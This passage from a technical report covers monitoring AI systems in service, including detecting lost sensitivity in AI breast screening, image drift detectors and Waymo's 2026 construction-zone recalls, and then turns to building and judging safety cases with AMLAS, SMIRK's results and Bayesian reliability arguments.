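So few of the women have cancer that a loss of sensitivity takes longer to show. To detect a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁, a programme needs about

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

cancers. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, *n* is about 85. At 8 cancers a week, that takes about 11 weeks.

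Even 11 weeks is optimistic, because the programme would have to know about every cancer the AI missed. Suppose a human reader finds half of the cancers that the AI misses, and the rest remain undetected for now. At 90% sensitivity, the AI finds 90 of every 100 cancers and the human finds five more, so the AI appears to have found 90 out of 95, or 95%. At 80% sensitivity, the AI finds 80 and the human finds ten more, so the AI appears to have found 80 out of 90, or 89%. The ten-point fall in sensitivity therefore appears as a six-point fall, and detecting it takes about 145 recorded cancers, or 18 weeks.

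The hidden cancers surface when women develop symptoms or return for their next screening. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to count them. By then, the supplier may have replaced the AI several times, so the programme would have an accurate figure for a version it no longer uses. The programme can run the current version on those women's stored images, which tests the new weights on cancers that were hard to find, but not on images from a newer scanner.

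### Changed images, steady accuracy

Because outcomes arrive so late, researchers have looked for warning signs in the images. Drift is a distribution shift that develops while a system is in service, and a drift detector compares recent inputs with older ones. Many use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes one measurement from each image and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

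*D* = the largest value of |*F*_old(*v*) − *F*_new(*v*)| over all values *v*.

If 30% of old images but 55% of new ones have a brightness below 100, the gap there is 0.25.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a network that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The team combined a statistical test with a second classifier that estimated how likely drift was. When images from another manufacturer's equipment suddenly replaced the usual ones, the test's *p*-value dropped from 0.41 to below 0.001. A sudden change in the patients' ages also gave a clear alarm, while a switch to images from the emergency department gave a weaker one (*p* = 0.05). The network's AUC was lower on the changed images in every case, so the alarms were useful.

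*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applied control charts to the images themselves, in simulations of 100 images a day for 60 days. The charts detected when other kinds of X-ray replaced chest X-rays, when children replaced adults and when the images came from a different public dataset. An upgrade like the one in Grampian may be harder to detect than these large changes, because the altered images still look ordinary to a radiologist.

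Inputs can also change without a visible loss of accuracy. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays, using both artificial changes and the arrival of COVID-19. The classifier's measured accuracy stayed roughly the same when the disease appeared, although the patients had changed. The team concluded that monitoring accuracy alone is a poor way to detect drift. The detectors' sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images and the type of patient.

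An AUC can be just as misleading. In Kelly and colleagues' 2026 silent trial, it held steady while the call-back rate rose.

If accuracy stays flat after a drift alarm, the network may be handling the new images well, or it may be doing poorly on a group too small to change the average much. Suppose a hospital labels 1,000 X-rays, of which 900 are familiar and 100 show a new disease. If the network is right on 85% of the familiar ones and 65% of the new ones, its overall accuracy is 83%. That is two points below the earlier 85%, which is within the margin of error of 2.3 points. Accuracy on the 100 new X-rays alone is 65%, with a margin of about nine points, which is clearly worse than 85%.

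A drift alarm is therefore a reason to label some of the changed images, but it is seldom enough reason to withdraw a system. Large hospitals will also get alarms about trivial changes. With 100 old and 100 new images, the gap *D* has to reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 10,000 of each it only has to reach 0.019. The hospital should set both a significance level and the smallest gap that matters to it.

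### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries and gives most of the dates below. The autumn dates come from news reports of a later recall.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
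| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review, which leads to limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
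| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Waymo records 11 more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Waymo lifted its first restrictions after operational changes that improved its awareness of freeway closures and its response to them. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA attributes this to the cars putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It is therefore unclear how many of the seven cars failed to recognise the zone and how many recognised it but gave it too little weight. A better detector would have helped only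 the cars that failed to recognise it.

The entries came in clusters. All the cars ran similar software, so when one made an error at a closure, others that followed could easily repeat it. The 13 entries therefore represent far fewer than 13 independent failures. A fleet also needs to share information quickly because errors can repeat in this way. The recall report does not give exact places or times, but if several of the Bay Area cars entered the same zone, closing it to the fleet after the first entry could have stopped the others.

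### Restricting, rolling back and repairing

The organisation should set its triggers for restricting or withdrawing the system before launch. During an incident, decision-makers are under pressure to keep the service running and can easily find a reason to wait for more data. The triggers below are hypothetical examples for the screening programme described earlier.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
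| A scanner reports a software version that isn't in the manifest | Withhold the AI's results from that scanner until someone has tested it |
| One machine's weekly call-back rate is above 9.6% | Stop using the AI on that machine and look for a change |
| The overall rate is outside 2.9% to 7.1% | Investigate within a day |
| The cumulative sum exceeds 23 | Investigate within a week |
| Measured sensitivity is significantly below 90% | Return to two human readers |

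When a rare event can kill someone, a single case should trigger a restriction, whatever the rate. If a car is confirmed to have driven among road workers, the company should close that area to its fleet without waiting for a statistically significant number of cases. A second case of the same kind elsewhere should lead to a wider restriction.

Restriction comes first because it doesn't require knowing the cause of a problem. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area entries, before it knew the root causes. It had done the same after the San Antonio flood. A hospital could similarly exclude images from one scanner, or let the AI select additional women for review but never clear them.

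Rollback helps only if a change to the recogniser caused the problem and the earlier version still suits the rest of the configuration. In Grampian, the AI hadn't changed, so returning to an older version would not have helped. The recall report doesn't link the construction-zone defect to a particular software release, so Waymo may not have had a safe earlier version to return to.

Waymo began installing the repair in less than a month. NHTSA published a first version of the recall report, dated 17 June, that only outlined the remedy. The amended version of 2 July describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available. Slowing down inside a zone is a useful second safeguard because it reduces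 the danger to workers even when the car has failed to stay out.

When a screening programme finds that its AI has become less sensitive, it also has to look for the cancers the AI missed. If sensitivity fell by ten percentage points and nobody noticed for 11 weeks, the AI would have missed about nine more of the roughly 88 cancers expected in that time. Radiologists can reread the 11,000 stored examinations, starting with those the AI scored just below the threshold, which gives the programme a second chance that a car does not have after failing to detect a pedestrian.

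### Evidence for a return to service

Installing a repair does not show that it works. Waymo's cars returned to freeways nine days after the company began installing the new software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which Waymo is again keeping off freeways as an interim measure.

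The spring entries fell within 38 days and the autumn incidents within 40, so the raw counts are similar. The June repair may still have had an effect. The fleet had grown, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that Waymo expanded its California service area in August. If the cars drove far more freeway miles in autumn, the rate per mile may have fallen. The number of entries per closed lane encountered would be a more useful measure, and Waymo could calculate it from its logs.

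According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones after earlier restrictions and corrections. The DMV also cited a Waymo car that appeared to try to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them.

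*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that, to return, Waymo has to show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. None of the published accounts gives a threshold for reliability. If the DMV wanted evidence that cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, the 3/*n* rule given earlier would require 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. Fifty test cars that each encountered two closures a day would need 30 days, provided they didn't keep driving past the same few closures.

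The order also makes local evidence hard to collect. It bars testing as well as passenger service on California's freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo can test with human drivers in other states, but it would have to argue that closures there resemble those in the Bay Area. Tests in California with a trained driver ready to take over would give more relevant evidence, but would put road workers at some risk.

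The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's late-2025 software update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. A company should therefore keep counting occurrences of the original failure for months after a repair, and set the number at which it would reopen the case.

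### Who must be told

The people who use the system's output need to know about a restriction first, because they can protect others immediately. For example, radiologists need to know that the AI no longer checks images from one scanner, and dispatchers need to know which roads the fleet can no longer use.

American vehicle rules require a manufacturer to report a defect to regulators within five working days of deciding that it affects safety. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June, and NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a report dated 12 June. Because the period starts with the decision, the two months between the first known entry and the decision did not count towards it. Waymo says it told state and federal regulators before it filed the recall (*Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, 2026). Manufacturers must normally notify owners and dealers as well, but Waymo owned every affected car.

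American hospitals must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer any death that a medical device may have caused, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. They have no general duty to report a malfunction that has hurt nobody. A hospital might therefore tell nobody outside about a doubled call-back rate or a drift alarm, even if other hospitals use the same product. A contract can require the hospital to report such changes to the supplier, and the supplier to warn its other customers.

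### Fleet owners and hospitals

A company that develops its system and owns the fleet can act quickly because it controls every step. Waymo could identify the affected cars from its own records, restrict them all, write new software and install it without asking anyone to bring in a car. A hospital can switch off a supplier's AI just as fast, but it can't repair the model and may not be able to obtain the previous version. It often has to persuade the supplier that the AI, rather than the scanner or the patients, is causing the problem.

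The hospital also has less data. At 8 cancers a week, it needs 11 weeks to detect the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A supplier with 20 such hospitals on the same configuration would have 160 cancers a week. Once the outcomes were known, about four days of data would be enough to detect the same fall if it affected every hospital. A fall at only one hospital would barely change the pooled figure, so the supplier also has to look at each site separately.

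A company that controls its fleet can still be slow to restrict it. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day. In the autumn, it recorded eight closed-lane incidents over more than five weeks and halted nationwide only after California had intervened. The company can act fastest, but it loses revenue when it stops, whereas a hospital that switches off an AI second reader can usually return to human readers if it has kept enough of them. A fleet owner therefore has a greater need for triggers that an outsider has agreed to, and for an outsider who can see the incident counts as they rise.

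## Building and judging the safety case

Waymo can return to California's freeways only after it shows that its cars respond reliably to construction zones, and someone must judge whether its evidence is good enough. A safety case sets out such evidence so that an outsider can check it. It starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city", and divides it into smaller claims about the parts until a test result, an analysis or a record can support each one directly. It also states the assumptions and the domain on which the claims depend.

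### From a braking car to its recogniser

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for the part of a safety case on a machine-learning component. Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, the simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, and published the result.

**1. Scope.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The recogniser therefore has to identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a time to collision under four seconds, and reject objects unlike those in its training data. Under the method of Hawkins and colleagues, a team can set a lower requirement if another sensor or a person would catch the component's errors, as long as the team allows for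 people's tendency to trust machines too much.

**2. Requirements.** The team turns these duties into numerical requirements that it can test. SMIRK has six for performance, including a position error of at most 50 centimetres and a processing speed of at least ten images a second.

**3. Data.** The training and test data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, the data had to include pedestrians at 10 to 100 metres, at every angle, standing still or running at up to 15 km/h. The box marked around each pedestrian could be at most 10% larger than necessary. A matrix shows which safety requirements each data requirement supports, so an assessor can see which claims a gap in the data would affect.

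**4. Learning.** The team records how it trained and chose the model, then tests it on data kept out of training. The SMIRK team compared models with one simple measure of accuracy, because a more complex one would have been harder to explain to an assessor.

**5. Verification.** People who did not work on the model test the finished version on data its developers have not used. Engineers from a separate company did this for SMIRK.

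**6. Deployment.** The team installs the model in the complete system and tests them together. SMIRK's testers identified 2,430 combinations of conditions such as speed, distance and crossing angle, and chose 25 scenarios that together included every pair of values. They added 13 scenarios with objects such as cubes and cones. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the objects.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Its top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements given to it, assuming those requirements are correct. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption.

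### Checking SMIRK's numbers

The table shows four of SMIRK's requirements and the results on the independent test data. The monitor is the separate network that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Recogniser alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
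| False alarms within 80 m | At most 0.1% of images | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection figures look low because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. For images with a pedestrian, SMIRK's detection rate was 99.9% without the monitor and 98.0% with it.

SMIRK failed one of its written requirements, although Borg and colleagues concluded that it met them all. The requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, so at most 1% can fail. With the monitor on, 2.3% failed, which is within the 3% limit used in the results table.

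The monitor was needed because the recogniser alone raised too many false alarms, but the monitor also rejected real pedestrians. Missed detections rose from 74 to 87 for women and from 54 to 2,600 for men. The average still met the requirement, so a reader who checked only the averages would not have noticed this difference.

The "men" in the independent test were all one figure, a male construction worker. The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the team kept three for this test: the worker, a businesswoman and a child. The men in the development data wore only casual or business clothes, so the monitor may have reacted to the worker's clothing. The 208,884 test images provide good evidence about distances and angles, but very little about how SMIRK would respond to people who look different.

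The SMIRK team took the 93% requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that the system could achieve it. They did not base it on an analysis of how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues recommend deriving such limits from the performance of an existing system, safety standards or the views of experts and users.

The braking tests have a similar weakness. SMIRK hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios, once at 15.99 metres per second after approaching at 16. That test still counted as a pass because the requirement was only to start braking. The pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, so perhaps no system could have stopped in time. If so, the safety case should say that the car cannot protect people in that situation.

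Outsiders can find these problems because the team published its requirements, results and data. A commercial developer may show an assessor much less.

### What the standards require

None of the main standards for vehicles and aircraft sets a minimum detection rate for a recogniser.

| Document | Publication | What it mainly requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, cars | Standard, 2022 | Hazard analysis, tests of known and unknown hazardous scenarios, monitoring in service | How much risk is acceptable and how much evidence is enough |
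| ISO/PAS 8800, cars | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Safety requirements, data management, testing and an assurance argument for AI components | Performance targets |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | Third edition, 2023 | A complete safety case, independent assessment and safety indicators in service | Test methods and pass marks |
| EASA concept paper, aircraft | Guidance, second issue 2024 | A documented learning process, data management and human oversight | The required performance, which depends on the aircraft function |
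| SAE ARP6983/ED-324, aircraft | In draft in 2025 | A development process for machine learning | The required performance, for the same reason |

A publicly available specification needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) early guidance, which covered only applications that assist a person. An applicant should agree with the authority on which edition applies and, in aviation, ask whether a final version of ARP6983/ED-324 has been published.

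The aviation documents and ISO/PAS 8800 rely mainly on a sound development process. ISO 21448 also requires demonstrated performance. According to Abrecht and colleagues, its clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires field monitoring to check the estimate of that risk. UL 4600 accepts evidence of both kinds if the argument connecting it to safety is sound.

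Aviation relies on process partly because testing can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges this difficulty.

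A good development process is weaker evidence of safety for a neural network than for conventional software because, as D'Amour and colleagues found, repeating the same training can produce a model with different weaknesses. The developer therefore also has to test the particular model that will go into service.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety through driving alone. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *F* is the chance of a fatality in any given mile, the number of fatality-free miles needed for confidence *C* is

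*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*).

With *C* = 0.95 and *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* is about 275 million miles. This is the 3/*n* rule for missed targets, applied to miles. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

The calculation shows only that the cars are no worse than the human average. If their actual fatality rate were the same as the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this type of model uses a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula above. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion, because that distance would involve about 96 deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be accurate.

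Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, questions the assumption of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove one hour a day on 250 days a year, as he assumes instead, they would cover 625 million miles a year. They would reach 275 million in a little over five months, but the public would already have been exposed to the risk by then.

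Even with a large fleet, if the company released new software every month, each version would cover only about 52 million miles, less than a fifth of the distance required. Combining the miles from different versions is valid only if none of them made the cars more dangerous.

Suppose version A has driven 275 million miles and version B has driven 10 million, both without a death. The fleet's total is 285 million miles, but B's miles show only that its fatality rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, or 27 times the human average. If B were twice as dangerous as a human driver, it would still have an 80% chance of completing those 10 million miles without a death.

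A new city raises the same doubt because the cars face different roads, weather and road users. It also changes the human benchmark. The rate of 1.09 covers all vehicles on all American roads, including motorcycles, whose fatality rate is about 20 times the average. A robotaxi that drives only on slow city streets should be compared with human drivers on those streets.

Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, accepts that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but he finds the calculation useful because it gives the best case. If a developer has too few miles even under that assumption, its claim is too optimistic.

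### What the assessor believed beforehand

Strigini's main criticism is that the calculation ignores everything except mileage. Every company does design reviews, simulations and track tests before it puts a car on the road, and these already give an assessor some confidence. Bayesian methods combine that prior confidence with the driving record. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible fatality rate, and nobody has such detailed beliefs.

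Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states one or two beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them. In a simple version, the assessor has confidence θ that the fatality rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The claim to prove is that the rate is at or below a higher limit *p*. In the worst case, the remaining belief lies just above *p*, where a dangerous car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

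θ / [θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−*n*(*p* − ε))].

The table takes *p* as the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε as a tenth of that.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about a quarter as many miles of driving as one who starts with 50%. At 95%, no driving is needed, and the whole claim depends on the earlier evidence. A developer who persuades the assessor to start at 90% instead of 80% avoids about 83 million miles of driving, so the starting confidence needs at least as much scrutiny as the mileage.

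### Carrying evidence to a new version or city

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to cases where an old system is replaced by one thought to be better. Engineers have long used the failure history of older mechanical systems to assess new ones, but this is harder with software because a small change can have large effects. The method uses the old system's history and requires little other prior knowledge, but the two systems must be similar and the assessor must have a justified degree of belief that the new one is better.

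*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the idea to driverless cars. Version A has driven in city A, and the developer wants to use version B in city B. The assessor has confidence φ that B in its city is safer than A was. If φ is 100%, A's clean miles count fully for B. With less certainty, basic probability gives a lower bound before B has driven at all:

confidence in B ≥ φ + confidence in A − 1.

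If the assessor is 95% confident in A and 80% confident that B is safer (φ), the guaranteed confidence in B is 75%. More driving by A can't raise that figure above 80%, so B needs tests of its own to reach 95%. If φ is 99%, then 96% confidence in A is enough to give 95% confidence in B. The paper likewise finds that with φ at 99%, B needs no driving for a range of A's mileages.

The assessor must still hold φ after seeing A's record. This is hard because a long clean record suggests that A is very safe, and the safer A is, the less likely B is to be even safer.

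In another of the paper's results, the developer wants to claim that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 80% confident that version B is safer than A. B still needs significantly more testing, which seems paradoxical. It needs more because the assessor had direct confidence that A met its engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably better than A. Supporting the same claim by mileage alone would take about 27.5 billion miles, so most of the support comes from the assessor's prior beliefs.

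The best evidence for φ comes from regression tests, which can show that B handles known scenes at least as well as A. But deaths are so rare that they often involve scenes missing from those tests. Waymo presumably expected its August 2025 release to be an improvement, but the new software led cars to drive past school buses. An assessor who had given that release a φ of 99% would have been too confident about at least one kind of scene.

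Later work relaxes some of the assumptions but adds others. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that stays in one city as the seasons change. Weather statistics, route details and traffic data may show that dangerous combinations of conditions are less common in the new season. The method turns that judgement into a conservative prior, so the developer needs to drive fewer new miles. Existing safety frameworks don't specify how much weight to give such a judgement.

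The judgement also covers only how often the car meets hazards. The recogniser may handle the new conditions worse, as the German-trained detector did with American cars, so the developer also needs to test the recogniser's accuracy locally before counting the old miles as evidence.

Many calculations assume that each mile or test is independent. This is doubtful for a fleet, as Waymo's clustered entries into construction zones showed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) let assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation, but assessors have to specify how strong those doubts are.

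Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. This is more useful in practice than a failure rate, for example when judging how likely a fleet is to get through the next year without a death. But their model assumes that each use is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, and a new release or city would again break that assumption.

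All these methods assume that the records are accurate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines how to assess a car when the types of failure are uncertain. If there were two such failures, the assessor calculates the confidence for every possible combination of types and uses the lowest result. Poor logs therefore lower the confidence a developer can claim, even if the car performed well.

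Together, these methods show how much a claim depends on belief and how much on testing, but they can't establish that the new version is better or that the new city is easier. If the developer has only a general impression on those points, the cautious choice is to give the old record no credit and restrict the new version until it has its own record.

### Objections to safety cases

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias can affect honest and competent teams, particularly when a launch date depends on the result.

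SMIRK shows that independent review, the usual reply, isn't enough on its own. Its developers held formal inspections with reviewers from several organisations, and separate engineers ran the final tests. The 3% limit for failed sequences still appeared in both the internal and the independent results. Reviewers need to trace each pass mark back to the original requirement, and they should be asked to find reasons the claim might be false. It also helps if their pay and future work don't depend on approval.

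A register of doubts is another protection. Each entry should name the claim in doubt, the person responsible and the evidence that would settle the matter. SMIRK's error log does part of this. For example, it records that the monitor was unreliable for objects close to the car, which is why the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. An assessor should be suspicious if every doubt is closed just before launch.

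Critics also argue that a developer can follow every procedure and still produce an unsafe system. AMLAS requires 34 documents and other items of evidence, and a team under pressure may focus on completing them. Every document can be in order even when a requirement is too weak, as with a braking test that the car passes while hitting a pedestrian at almost full speed. A safety case is still better than a checklist in this respect, because an assessor can ask how each document supports the claim and reject those that don't.

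The hardest objection concerns assumptions that nobody can test. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians. The other 5% is doubt about the argument itself, such as whether the test data resemble the real streets. If the assessor can't say how bad the detector would be in that case, the worst-case chance that it misses the next pedestrian is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

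More tests of the same kind might lower the proven miss rate from 1% to 0.1%, but the worst case would fall only to 5.1%. Halving the doubt about the assumptions would lower the worst case to about 3.5%. Paying for a small set of images from the actual streets may therefore strengthen the claim more than paying for another million simulated ones.

Developers who can't prove an assumption in advance can still watch for signs that it has failed. Hodge and colleagues argue that a system should keep checking its safety requirements in operation and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. For the pedestrian detector in the snowy city, one assumption might be that ice seldom blocks the camera. The matching safety indicator would be the share of trips with a blocked lens, and the safety case should state how high that share can get before the cars stop running.

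Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance update the confidence in a parking system's safety argument while the car is driving. They use a network of probabilities to link conditions such as fog, rain and light to the reliability of the car's object detector. As these conditions change, the network recalculates the detector's expected performance and how uncertain that estimate is. This helps only with conditions that the engineers included and the sensors can measure.

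Indicators work best for frequent events such as blocked lenses and false alarms. A fatality rate changes too slowly to serve as an indicator, so developers use near misses and traffic violations instead. They then have to show that these rise and fall with the risk of serious harm.

### Questions for an assessor

If the answer to one of these questions is weak, the assessor should leave the affected claim out of the approval until the developer has better evidence, for example by excluding a camera, a type of road or a group of patients. A weak answer doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

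| Question | A weak answer |
|---|---|
| Which exact configuration produced this evidence? | "The current version." |
| Why is this detection rate high enough? | "A published example uses the same figure." |
| How many different people, sites and sensors are in the test data? | "We tested on over 200,000 images." |
| Which group has the worst results when every monitor is on? | "The average meets the requirement." |
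| Does each pass mark match the written requirement? | "The report shows that every test passed." |
| What has changed since the tests, and why do the old results still apply? | "The new version is better." |
| How confident were you before the road tests, and on what evidence? | "Our engineers were very confident." |
| How will the system know that it has left its domain, and what will it do? | "It isn't designed for those conditions." |
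| Who tried to prove the safety case wrong, and what did you change as a result? | "An independent team approved the documents." |
| What result in service would make you withdraw the claim? | "We haven't had a serious accident." |
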